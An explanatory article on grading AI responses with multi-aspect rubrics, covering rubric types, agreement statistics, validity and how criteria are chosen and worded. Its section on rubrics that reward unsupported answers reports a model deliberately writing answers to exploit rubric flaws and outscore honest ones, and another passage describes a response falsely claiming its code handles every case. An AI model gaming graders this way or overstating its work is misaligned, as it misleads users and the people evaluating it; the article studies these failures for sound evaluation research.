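# Grading AI Responses with Multi-Aspect Rubrics: How the Design of a Rubric Shapes the Judgement

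## What a multi-aspect rubric is and how it produces a score

A rubric is a written guide that lists what to judge in a piece of work and how to score it. Teachers have graded essays with rubrics for decades. Since about 2023, AI researchers and companies have also used them to grade the responses of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A multi-aspect rubric covers several qualities of a response, called aspects, such as accuracy, completeness and tone. Each aspect has at least one criterion, a written statement or question that the grader applies to the response. The grader can be a person or a language model, which is called a model judge in this role.

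People grade with rubrics because many requests have no single right answer. A program can check a sum or test whether code works, but it can't check a travel plan or a letter of condolence in the same way. Older automatic metrics count how much wording a response shares with a reference answer, but two good travel plans may share very little. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes such metrics as ineffective for open-ended questions. If a model judge is asked only whether a response is good, the criteria stay implicit in the model, as *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, points out. A rubric keeps the criteria separate from the judge who applies them, so people can inspect and change the criteria without changing the judge.

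Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a one-day walking tour of Lisbon for a 78-year-old, in under 200 words. Lisbon is hilly and full of stairs, so a reasonable rubric might have five criteria. Two responses come back:

| Criterion | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| The facts are accurate | met | not met |
| The plan includes rest stops | not met | met |
| The route is step-free | not met | met |
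| The response is under 200 words | met | not met |
| The tone is warm | met | met |

### From prompt to score

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source framework that takes a prompt, a rubric and a response as input. The software sends the model judge a separate request for each criterion, so response A needs five requests. The judge answers each request with "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess" and adds a sentence or two of explanation that cites evidence from the response. For the step-free criterion, the explanation might point to a staircase halfway through the morning. A rule then combines the five verdicts into one number. In the simplest case, this is the share of criteria met, though most rules can also give some criteria more weight than others.

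By that simplest rule, A and B both score 3 out of 5, but they are not interchangeable for someone who can't manage stairs. Readers can see the difference only if they look at the verdicts behind the totals.

If the judge can't tell whether A's facts are accurate, the software can skip that criterion, which leaves A with 2 out of 4, or count it as a failure, which leaves A with 2 out of 5. Three judges could settle each criterion by majority vote, which would take fifteen requests per response. The explanations help a person audit the result, but Rao and Callison-Burch warn that a model's explanation is an after-the-fact rationalisation and doesn't replace human review.

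### Analytic and holistic, general and prompt-specific

The Lisbon rubric is analytic, which means the grader scores each criterion separately. With a holistic rubric, the grader weighs everything together and gives one overall score. A holistic grader may still read all five criteria first, but the weighing happens in the grader's head (or in the model), so nobody can say afterwards how much the missing rest stops lowered response A's score.

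Holistic grading is quicker, and with a model judge it can be cheaper, since one request replaces five. Rao and Callison-Burch prefer analytic rubrics as a default. Scoring each aspect separately reduces the risk of a halo effect, where an impression of one aspect influences the scores on others. It also lets a researcher measure agreement on each criterion and find the unreliable ones, and it shows a developer what to fix. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, add a finer category, the atomic rubric, in which every criterion is a yes-or-no proposition. The Lisbon rubric would count as atomic. Many analytic rubrics instead use a scale, such as 1 to 5, with a short description of what a response must be like to earn each score.

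Rubrics also differ in how many prompts they cover. A general rubric applies the same criteria to every prompt, while a prompt-specific rubric is written for a single prompt. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, give a medical example. A general criterion might require a response to include all relevant clinical facts. A prompt-specific one might require guidance on the acetaminophen (paracetamol) dose for a user who weighs 50 kg. A judge applying the general criterion has to know which facts are relevant, whereas an expert has already worked that out for the specific one.

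The main drawback is that the expert has to repeat that thinking for each new prompt. ResearcherBench, a test of AI research assistants that Rao and Callison-Burch used in their experiments, has 65 questions and needed 931 criteria, about 14 per question. In practice, the two types can be hard to tell apart. "The tone is warm" would fit thousands of prompts, while "the route is step-free" fits the Lisbon request but not a request to explain inflation.

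### Scoring one response or comparing two

A grader can also make a preference judgement, which means seeing two responses and picking the better one without scoring either. Zheng and colleagues describe the trade-off for model judges. Comparison can reveal small differences that separate scores don't show, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of responses. Ten responses make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Scoring each response separately avoids this growth, though the scores may shift if someone changes the judge model.

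When a judge compares two responses, their order can also affect the verdict. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues gave three judges pairs of very similar answers, then swapped the order and asked again. GPT-4 was the most consistent, giving the same verdict in both orders on about 65% of pairs. The test was deliberately hard, and even people sometimes couldn't tell the answers apart. A judge that sees one response at a time can't make this mistake.

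People combine the two methods when they score two responses with a rubric and pick the one with the higher score. The two Lisbon responses have equal scores, so neither wins.

### Where rubrics came from

Rubrics grew out of the scoring of school essays. *What Is Old Is New Again*, a history of writing assessment, recounts how Joseph Mayer Rice described in 1903 sorting compositions into five piles from "excellent" to "failure", and boasted of getting through 60 to 70 an hour. Milo Hillegas's 1912 scale gave teachers sample texts of rising quality to compare with their pupils' work. Scales that scored separate elements of writing followed in the 1920s. In 1961 Paul Diederich and two colleagues at the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, analysed the comments of readers who had sorted papers guided only by their own taste, and found five factors behind the sorting: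 ideas, form, flavour, mechanics and wording. Suskie (2015), in *An assessment beach read*, traces the modern analytic rubric to a rating slip that Diederich had developed from those factors by 1974. The slip had eight criteria on a five-point scale and gave double weight to ideas and organisation. Such guides came to be called "rubrics" around 1977, though the word first referred to what would now be called a holistic rubric.

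Researchers began to use language models seriously as graders in 2023. That year, Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4's choices between chatbot answers matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. G-Eval, also from 2023, prompted a language model with explicit criteria and evaluation steps. Researchers have since used language models to grade medical, legal and scientific responses, often with rubrics of a dozen or more criteria.

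### Measuring agreement

The first grader's 60% for response A doesn't mean much if a second grader would have given it a different score. The simplest check is raw agreement, the share of verdicts on which two graders match. Its well-known weakness is that when nearly every response meets a criterion, two graders who almost always say "met" will agree most of the time, even without reading the responses.

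Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could have been:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and negative values are worse than chance. Take two graders who each give 100 verdicts:

| | Grader 2: met | Grader 2: not met |
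|---|---|---|
| **Grader 1: met** | 75 | 10 |
| **Grader 1: not met** | 10 | 5 |

The two graders match on 80 of the 100 items, so raw agreement is 80%. Each grader says "met" 85 times. If their verdicts were independent, both would say "met" on 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of the items and both would say "not met" on 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%. Chance agreement is therefore 74.5%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.22.

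That is far below 80% because the graders in the table each found 15 failures but agreed on only 5 of them. If the 80 matches had been split evenly between "met" and "not met", chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.60. The two model judges that Rao and Callison-Burch ran on ResearcherBench had slightly lower raw agreement than these graders, 78.5%, but a higher kappa, 0.53.

Some statisticians think kappa corrects too much for chance. Two graders may both say "met" 85% of the time because 85% of the responses do meet the criterion, yet kappa would still count much of their agreement as chance. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* reports this objection and a second one, that kappa's model of chance assumes graders are always guessing. For such reasons, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of model judges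 with lopsided validation sets, omits kappa and reports two alternatives alongside raw agreement. PABAK fixes chance agreement at 50% when there are two possible verdicts. Gwet's AC1 uses an estimate of chance agreement that shrinks as the verdicts become more lopsided. For the 100 verdicts above, PABAK is 0.60 and AC1 is about 0.73.

So one table yields 0.22, 0.60 or 0.73, depending on the definition of chance agreement. If the purpose of grading is to catch failures, the low figure is probably the better warning here. Reporting the raw agreement and the counts as well is safest. When both graders say "met" every time, the kappa formula divides zero by zero, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls the result "undefined, not perfect".

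Ordinary kappa counts every mismatch the same. That suits yes-or-no verdicts but not a scale from 1 to 5, where a 4 against a 5 is a minor disagreement and a 1 against a 5 is a serious one. Quadratic-weighted kappa penalises each mismatch by the square of the distance between the two scores, so a gap of four points gets sixteen times the penalty of a gap of one. It then compares the total penalty with the penalty expected by chance. On a set of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch's model judge gave exactly the reference score on only 38% to 58% of items, depending on the criterion, but was within one step on 85% to 93%. For the naturalness of the writing, quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.72.

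Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two graders. For larger groups, researchers mostly use Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which have the same zero point and maximum.

Rank correlation measures how similarly two graders order the responses, ignoring the scores themselves. Spearman's version correlates the two graders' rankings. Kendall's takes every pair of responses and compares how often the graders put the pair in the same order with how often they put it in opposite orders. Both run from −1 to 1. They suit anyone who only wants to know which response, or which chatbot, is better. They don't detect severity, a grader's tendency to score consistently lower than a reference. If one grader gives every response exactly one point less than another, their rank correlation is 1 but their raw agreement is zero. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, therefore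 reports the average size of the gap between judge and human grades alongside the correlations. It also reports kappa for the pass/fail decision, since a judge can order the responses well and still set the pass mark too high or too low.

Preference accuracy is the share of response pairs in which a grading method, such as a rubric, picks the response that people preferred. Random guessing gets 50%, and 100% is usually out of reach because people disagree with each other. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts independently judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats that figure as a practical ceiling. A good method could exceed it, because a majority of three votes is steadier than a single vote and so may be easier to match than another expert's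 choice. Even so, 66% accuracy on such pairs is a much stronger result than it would be if the experts always agreed.

### Reliability and validity

When both graders have equal standing, most of these statistics describe reliability, which is whether another grader, or the same grader on another day, would give the same score. Validity, by contrast, is whether a score measures what it should. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide to using model judges, takes its definition of validity from measurement theory, where scores are valid when people can meaningfully interpret them in terms of the concept they are supposed to assess.

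Graders can apply a rubric consistently even when it fails to measure the intended quality. Suppose two model judges mark the Lisbon route as step-free whenever the response contains the phrase "step-free". They will agree every time, even if the route goes up a staircase. It is harder for a rubric to measure the intended quality when graders apply it inconsistently, because their scores are then partly noise. A model that learns to copy one of those graders may be copying a habit instead of learning to measure that quality.

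Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare a judge that is reliable but not valid to a thermometer stuck at one reading. They argue that a valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit changes only the surface of a text, and change it when an edit alters the thing being judged. They tried both kinds of edit on seven model judges deciding whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. When set to be steady under surface edits, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of those edits, but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. Most earlier work on judge bias had tested only surface edits, on which these judges do very well.

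The gap also shows up when people try to repair a rubric. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five model judges grade news summaries, found the parts of the rubric on which the judges disagreed most, and had another model rewrite those parts more clearly. Agreement among the judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.577 to 0.646, but agreement with human experts did not detectably change. Han and Kim attribute this to ambiguous criteria having several possible readings. The rewriting model had no information about which reading the experts held, so it could choose one that all the judges then shared but the experts didn't. They suggest using the judges' disagreements to find the ambiguous criteria, and a small set of human labels or the experts' original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean.

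## Choosing which aspects to list, and who chooses them

The two Lisbon responses tied at 3 out of 5. If the rubric's author had forgotten the step-free criterion, response A would have won with 3 out of 4 to the other's 2, and the 78-year-old would have got the route with the staircase. A grader might well have noticed the stairs but would have had no place in the rubric to record them. An aspect missing from the list has no official weight, however much it matters to the user.

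An unnecessary criterion can do as much harm. If the author adds "each stop has its own heading" to the original five, and only B has headings, B wins 4 to 3 even though its facts are still wrong. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case with a question whose answer is Canberra. The rubric has one criterion for correctness and two for style, so a wrong answer in the favoured style outscores a correct answer that meets neither style criterion.

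### Aspects drawn from readers' own grades

A rubric author who doesn't want to rely on intuition can study what experienced readers respond to. Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, had 53 readers from six fields, including English teachers, lawyers and business executives, grade 300 papers by college freshmen without any shared standard. On a nine-grade scale, 94% of the papers received at least seven different grades, and none received fewer than five. The median correlation between readers was 0.31.

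Diederich and colleagues then applied factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlations. They found five factors, ranging from ideas to wording, that correspond to five "schools of thought" among the readers. Each factor is something one group of readers cared about more than the others did, so with a rubric that lists all five, every reader also has to score what mattered most to the other schools. But more than half of the variation in grades was either random or peculiar to one reader, so five shared aspects can't account for it.

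Critics later called the study reductive. Haswell, once one of those critics, judges it less harshly in *Review Essay* (2014). He points out that Diederich meant the rating scale that grew out of the study to give teachers a common vocabulary for settling disagreements, and that Diederich had drafted a student record with 97 items in 1952. Few graders would be willing to use a list that long, and research on model judges began with lists much closer in length to Diederich's list of five.

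### Fixed lists and prompt-specific lists

SummEval, a 2021 collection of human ratings of news summaries, has four aspects: coherence, consistency with the source article, fluency and relevance. HelpSteer2, a 2024 collection of rated chatbot responses, has five: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Researchers need to write a list like this only once. Because every response is scored on the same aspects, they can also average the scores over thousands of prompts to compare models on an aspect such as coherence.

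But broad aspects often fail to separate better responses from worse ones. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) tested this with HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, for which physicians wrote the criteria. HealthBench has three levels of criteria: five general aspects, such as accuracy and completeness; 37 criteria that many conversations share; and criteria specific to a single conversation. Several model judges chose between a physician's response and a worse one, using each level in turn and also no rubric. The judges were consistently most accurate with the conversation-specific criteria. With broader ones, they often marked both responses as meeting the criterion, which produced many ties.

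The experiment somewhat favoured prompt-specific criteria, though, because the researchers made the worse responses by having a model follow rubrics from other, randomly chosen conversations. Those responses meet a different person's needs, and a prompt-specific list is ideally suited to catching that mismatch.

In *CriticGen* (2026), people rated the two kinds of list on 240 question-and-answer pairs. A fixed list of nine aspects scored 3.33 out of 5 for relevance, while lists that a model wrote for each pair scored 3.97. The gap in coverage was smaller, with 4.03 for the fixed list and 4.24 for the tailored ones. This suggests that nine general aspects cover most of what people care about, but that some of them have little to do with any given answer. The tailored lists mainly added criteria for specific omissions.

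### Requirements that users leave unsaid

The word limit is the only criterion in the Lisbon rubric that the user stated. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls such requirements explicit and contrasts them with implicit ones, which a reader has to infer from the situation. For example, an explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents should avoid jargon even if the user doesn't ask for that.

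Different people choose different criteria. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), which collected criteria from domain experts, lay users and language models, found that lay users emphasised clarity, readability, format and tone, and put less weight on technical correctness. If only patients wrote the rubric for a medical chatbot, it might cover the clarity of the advice well but its accuracy only thinly.

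Rubric authors also miss requirements because they haven't yet seen how responses go wrong. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners build automatic checks for a model that picked out named entities, such as companies, from tweets. A tool suggested criteria, which the participants could edit, and they then graded outputs as good or bad. As they graded, they changed their minds about the criteria, a pattern the researchers named criteria drift.

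Some of the drift came from participants adding criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. Participants also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two began by failing any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both decided to require only that most entities be proper nouns. On two occasions, one of them also marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

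Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before grading some outputs. They note that teachers also revise their rubrics while marking. A study of nine people can't show how common drift is, and it isn't clear that every revision is an improvement. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* asks whether people are discovering what they want or just reacting to the outputs they see. In that study, some topics appeared less often in people's criteria after they had reviewed outputs, possibly because concrete examples narrowed their attention. The change from "all" to "most" proper nouns could be a sensible correction or a lowering of the standard to fit what the model produced.

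### RubricBench: the same judges with different lists

Zhang and colleagues had annotators write criteria from the prompt alone, so that no criterion could favour a response the annotator had already seen.

The team started from existing collections of human preferences and kept only the pairs of responses that were hard to judge for at least one of three reasons. The prompt might combine several requirements, some of them implicit. The worse response might look better because it was at least 1.5 times as long, had better formatting or sounded more confident. A correct conclusion might also hide errors in the reasoning. This left 1,147 pairs, mostly from general chat, coding and science. For each prompt, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria, and a senior reviewer merged the lists, keeping only the criteria both annotators supported. Most prompts had four to six criteria in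 the final list.

Each model judge then chose between the responses in three conditions: with no rubric, with criteria it had written itself, and with the human criteria. The table gives the judges' preference accuracy.

| Judge | No rubric | Model-written criteria | Human-written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
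| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Without a rubric, two of the judges did worse than guessing, which can happen when the worse response in a pair often looks better. Writing criteria first helped DeepSeek-v3.2 a great deal and Gemini-3-Flash hardly at all. Switching to the human criteria then added 22 to 28 points for every judge. Since the judge and the procedure stayed the same, this gain must come from the difference between the lists of criteria.

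People also do worse with a bad list. On a random sample of 100 pairs, human graders chose correctly 92% of the time with the human criteria and 61% of the time with Gemini's criteria. Gemini scored 83% and 54% on the same sample.

### What the model-written lists got wrong

Zhang and colleagues compared the criteria generated by five published methods with the human lists, criterion by criterion. The methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the criteria they produced matched nothing on the human list. CheckEval had the best recall, but it starts from broad criteria that people have chosen. RocketEval had the lowest share of unmatched criteria, but it produced only about four per prompt and recovered 35% of the human ones.

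The paper calls the unmatched share a "hallucination rate", but that is probably too harsh. A generated criterion counted as a match only if it would accept and reject essentially the same responses as a human one, so a reasonable criterion that the annotators hadn't thought of, or had phrased more narrowly, counted as a hallucination. When another model rated how necessary each criterion was for the prompt, it put 17.9% of the model-written criteria in the lowest category, against 10.1% of the human ones. That difference is real, but 17.9% is far below the 76% that went unmatched, so the low recall seems the more serious problem.

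Generating more criteria doesn't improve accuracy. When the number of sampled rubrics rose from 4 to 32, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini-3-Flash's stayed at about 57%. Having the model revise its rubric over several rounds also made little difference. More human criteria did help. Gemini-3-Flash scored 75.4% with two randomly chosen human criteria per prompt and 85.3% with up to eight, so even two human criteria worked far better than a full generated list. A model that omits a requirement once will presumably tend to omit it again, so further samples mostly repeat earlier criteria or add noise.

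One of the paper's cases shows how an omission from a rubric can reverse the verdict. A user asks for generic Java code that converts SQL database queries into queries for MongoDB, another database system, and handles "all the cases". No short program can do that. The human-written rubric requires a response to state this, specify which subset of queries it supports and implement that subset. The model-written rubric requires the code to handle all cases and to use a particular software library and design pattern that the user had not mentioned. One response offers a partial converter and claims that it handles everything. The other says that the full task is infeasible and proposes a limited version. The honest response wins under the human-written rubric but loses under the model-written one for being incomplete.

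The same thing happened when a user asked how much 120,000 in savings would earn over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The model-written criteria favoured a response that assumed 3% over one that asked for the rate. Results were even worse on safety prompts. With one method of generating criteria, Gemini-3-Flash judged 25% of the safety pairs correctly, against 91% with the human criteria, because the generated criteria rewarded carrying out requests that a chatbot should refuse.

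Zhang and colleagues picked pairs that mislead judges who go by appearances, which limits what these results show. A model that goes by appearances when judging may well do the same when writing criteria. On ordinary pairs, where the better response usually looks better too, a judge using a mediocre list would often reach the right verdict anyway. The gap of about 27 points for Gemini-3-Flash is therefore evidence that models miss requirements that decide hard cases, but not an estimate of how much accuracy a typical user of generated rubrics loses.

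### Models do better with general aspects

Models come much closer to human authors when they write a fixed list. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) present GER-Eval, a framework that tests whether models can write criteria and then apply them. They gave five models from 2024, including GPT-4o, a description of the task for each of four datasets: SummEval, HelpSteer2, SumPubMed (biomedical summaries) and USR (dialogues). The models proposed five to seven criteria per dataset. Averaged over the datasets, 67% to 92% of a model's distinct criteria matched one on the human list.

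In RubricBench, the comparable share was only 24% to 46%. The two studies matched criteria in different ways, but much of the difference probably comes from what the models had to write. A model listing criteria for a good summary will include coherence, as most people would. Recognizing that a particular user has asked for something impossible is much harder. The GER-Eval figure also does not measure omissions. It is the share of the models' criteria that people had also listed, so a model could score 100% while missing half of the human list.

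Siro and colleagues then had the models score responses. Models using their own criteria were fairly consistent with themselves, giving the same score with and without worked examples on 41% to 92% of items, depending on the model and dataset. Different models agreed less with each other. When the models applied the human criteria instead, their scores correlated with people's at about 0.8 to 0.9 on HelpSteer2 and the dialogues, about 0.5 on SummEval and below 0.3 on the biomedical summaries. Listing the right aspect helps little if the judge lacks the knowledge to assess it. Newer models know more biomedicine than GPT-4o did, so the biomedical figure may be out of date.

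### Needless criteria that look sensible

Yang and colleagues show that reviewers can easily miss harmful criteria like the style criteria that make the correct answer lose in the Canberra case. They took standard rubrics from three benchmarks, had a model add one plausible but harmful criterion to each, and asked two other models which version was better. When these models read only the rubrics, they were right 72% of the time in the best of six tests and between 15% and 40% in the other five. The longer rubric apparently tended to look more thorough. When the models instead compared responses written to satisfy each version, they were right 65% to 91% of the time.

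Even comparing responses can mislead. Yang and colleagues use the example of a question asking which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime. Suppose someone proposes the criterion "check the options in at least two separate reasoning steps". An obvious test is to edit a response that meets the criterion so that it no longer does, and see whether it gets worse. It does, which makes the criterion look useful, but the response gets worse because the edit removes the explanation and leaves only "29".

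A second test avoids this problem. A model writes the best response it can that fails a criterion such as "29 is the only option not divisible by 3", then edits the response to meet it. If the edited version is no better, the criterion is unnecessary. *Rubrics on Trial* keeps a new criterion only if it passes both tests. A person who writes rubrics by hand could also use the second test, by trying to imagine an excellent response that fails the criterion. Many excellent responses would fail "each stop has its own heading", but none would fail "the route is step-free".

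### Rubrics that reward unsupported answers

The two responses in the SQL case already existed, but a model training against a rubric, or a person who has read it, can write a response to exploit its flaws. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this works, using tasks whose questions call for a firm conclusion that the supplied documents don't support. An honest answer has to say that the support is missing. Eleven models each wrote rubrics for 150 of these tasks. Claude Opus 5 then read each rubric and wrote an answer to score as high as possible, and a smaller model graded that answer alongside an honest one. A rubric counted as exploited if the unsupported answer scored at least as high as the honest one.

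One task requires a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents report no trials of prevention. A rubric written by one of Anthropic's Sonnet models gave full credit on one criterion for the answer "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials meant zero probability. The answer that asserted 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, that the documents supported no estimate, scored 36.

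Rubrics by Opus 5 failed least often, on 8% of the tasks, and those by GPT-5.4-mini most often, on 26%. On 45 tasks that the researchers chose for their difficulty, failure rates ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics that followed a prepared list of permitted and prohibited claims were never exploited on these 45 tasks, so a safe rubric was possible. Telling the models to reward faithful handling of evidence helped somewhat, but Sonnet 5's rubrics still failed on 49% of the hard tasks, down from 67%.

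The exploitation rate depends heavily on which model decides whether an answer is unsupported. For one set of 45 rubrics and answers, it was 33% with Opus 5 as the checker, 67% with a Gemini model and 76% with a GPT model. Opus 5 was the checker for the main results, so their range of 8% to 26% is too low if the stricter models are right.

### Better generators

Several groups have tried to close the gap by changing how models write the list. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) has a model break quality down step by step into a tree of increasingly specific criteria, and finds that this recovers expert criteria that a model may miss when it writes a flat list in one go.

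Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, let example responses guide the process. Their system first collects responses to the prompt from a strong model and a weak one. It drafts five rubrics and measures each criterion by its edge:

edge = share of strong-model responses that pass − share of weak-model responses that pass

If four of five strong responses and one of three weak ones pass a criterion, its edge is 0.80 − 0.33, or 0.47. The system keeps the draft with the highest average edge, adds criteria to fill gaps, and removes any that have a clearly negative edge or that an evasive response could satisfy. But an edge can't distinguish good qualities from mere habits. If strong models tend to use headings and weak ones don't, a criterion about headings will have a high edge.

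The researchers tested the rubrics on responses from eight other models and compared the resulting rankings with those from expert rubrics on four benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.428, against 0.393 for the best competing method. Two of the steps, borrowing criteria from the rejected drafts and checking the rubric against the prompt's stated requirements, didn't raise the correlation. The biggest gain, from 0.362 to 0.388, came from having the system write deliberately bad responses and turn their defects into criteria. This fits with criteria drift, where people thought of new criteria after seeing outputs fail in new ways.

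*From Relevance to Utility* (2026), on the search function of the Chinese chatbot Yuanbao, also found that it helps to include faults in a rubric. A model judge compared sets of search results using model-written rubrics, and its verdicts agreed with people's on 79.3% of 2,000 pairs, up from 68.7% with no rubric. Agreement fell to 72.8% without the negative criteria, which penalise faults, and to 74.3% without the finer sub-criteria. Generated rubrics raised agreement by more than 10 points here, far more than they did for most judges on RubricBench. These pairs were probably easier, since the judge reached 68.7% without a rubric.

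On RubricBench itself, progress has been slow. Rubricon's criteria picked the preferred response 59.8% of the time, counting only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The next-best method, a coding agent that could build the rubric in any way, got 59.3%. Both are well below the 85% that Gemini-3-Flash reached with human criteria on the full set.

### Experts make mistakes too

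Experts also write poor criteria, although most of these studies treat the expert's list as the right answer. Tkachenko and colleagues excluded the chemistry tasks in the ProfBench benchmark from their tests because some of the expert criteria were vague or inconsistent about numerical precision. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) reports confirmed errors in expert rubrics for finance. Three in-house analysts compared an expert rubric with a generated one for each of 45 finance queries, without being told which was which. All three preferred the generated rubrics significantly more often.

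That favours generated lists, though the analysts judged the rubrics by reading them, and the models that used this method in *Rubrics on Trial* did badly. When the *FinAutoRubric* researchers used rubrics to score real responses from ProfBench, the generated ones agreed with human graders slightly more often than rubrics from any other source, but the difference was within the noise. Generated rubrics may therefore be about as good as an expert's for finance questions, but this is less likely when the deciding requirement is missing from the prompt.

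Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts review and edit whatever their system produces, which should still take far less time than writing a rubric from scratch. In Shankar and colleagues' study, where practitioners worked this way, eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggested criteria reflected what they wanted, and one said it helped with writer's block. The two who graded some outputs before choosing their criteria found that very useful, and one of them discovered rules that weren't in the prompt. A participant who had started with the criteria regretted it, and thought the tool should make everyone look at at least 20 examples first.

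## Wording the criteria

Two graders who never speak to each other can easily interpret the same criterion differently. Even the practitioners in Shankar and colleagues' study reinterpreted their own criteria as they graded. Careful wording leaves less for graders to interpret.

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), a framework for auditing and repairing rubrics, checks every criterion for five properties. A criterion should measure one behaviour and should not contradict itself. A grader should be able to apply it using only the prompt, the response and any supplied material. The criterion should also describe concretely what earns a high or a low score, and make clear when it applies.

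Rubric writers often break the first rule. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a single ten-point item for a summary that is clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging. A grader who finds the summary accurate but dull has no rule for how many points to take off. One of the paper's own examples of a sound rubric, for an email declining a meeting, also breaks the rule. It gives two points to an email that declines and proposes another time, which are two requirements, and the prompt asked only for the first.

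A clear criterion can also lack the information graders need to apply it. If the criterion for a set of 30 invoices is "Totals are correct", every grader has to redo the sums, and some will get them wrong. Listing the correct totals in the rubric solves this. "The restaurants are open right now" is harder to fix, because the rubric's author has to name a source to check and say what to do if two sources conflict.

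It matters most to state when a criterion applies if a response may lack the feature being judged. For example, if a criterion says that the citations support the claims, and a response has no citations, one grader may fail the response and another may skip the criterion.

Most criteria describe something good, so a verdict of "met" adds to the score. A negative criterion describes a fault, so "met" subtracts from the score. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 101 research prompts with 2,593 criteria written by human experts, words its negative criteria as faults. For the Lisbon tour, one might be "the plan includes a museum that is closed that day". If the criterion were instead "the plan avoids closed museums" and had a negative weight, good plans would lose points.

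Negative criteria are useful because positive ones rarely catch padding. *RubricRobustness* (Sharma, Kenstler and Liu) added irrelevant material to responses and scored them with rubrics from the HealthBench and WildBench benchmarks. The score often didn't fall by 25% until more than 35% of the sentences had been altered. A grader looking for required content can still find it among the padding.

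### Rewriting "suitable for an older person"

Suppose the Lisbon rubric had started with one vague criterion, "the plan is suitable for an older person". The table shows how the part about stairs could be made usable.

| Change | Wording | Disagreement it removes |
|---|---|---|
| One requirement per item | The route is step-free. (Rest stops become a separate criterion.) | Whether stairs, rests or distance decide the verdict, and how to grade a plan that gets only one of them right |
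| Observable evidence | No part of the walk uses a street on the attached list of streets with steps. | Whether to believe the response when it calls itself step-free |
| Scope | Steps inside buildings or onto trams don't count. | Whether a museum staircase fails the plan |
| Rule for doubtful cases | If the plan doesn't say how to get from one stop to the next, mark "not met". | Whether to give the plan the benefit of the doubt |
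| Examples | Met: "take the lift up to the castle". Not met: "a short climb up the steps to the viewpoint". | Whether a lift is acceptable, and whether a few steps are too few to matter |

The third change is debatable, since someone who can't climb a staircase may not manage a high step onto a tram either. But the author can notice and fix this problem much more easily when the rule is written down than when each grader has a private one about trams.

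"The plan includes rest stops" needs similar treatment. Graders could disagree about whether a café, a church pew or a tram ride is a rest, and about how many rests are enough. "The plan names somewhere to sit at least once in every 45 minutes of walking" settles most of that, but it fails a plan with a bench after 50 minutes, which is hardly worse than one with a bench after 45. Aich and colleagues call a criterion rigid when it is stricter than the prompt requires. Making a criterion more precise usually improves agreement between graders, but it can also move the criterion away from what the user needs. The test from *Rubrics on Trial*, trying to imagine an excellent response that fails the criterion, helps here too.

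These wording changes make it easier to see the assumption that this 78-year-old needs a step-free route, but they don't establish whether it is true, since some people of that age walk up hills with ease. That question is part of choosing the aspects.

### When more than one verdict is reasonable

For other criteria, such as "the tone is warm", a single grader may think that "met" and "not met" would both be fair. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It differs from ordinary disagreement, in which each grader is sure of one verdict and the verdicts conflict. The paper traces it to missing context, such as the culture of the person reading the response, and to an incomplete definition of the quality being graded.

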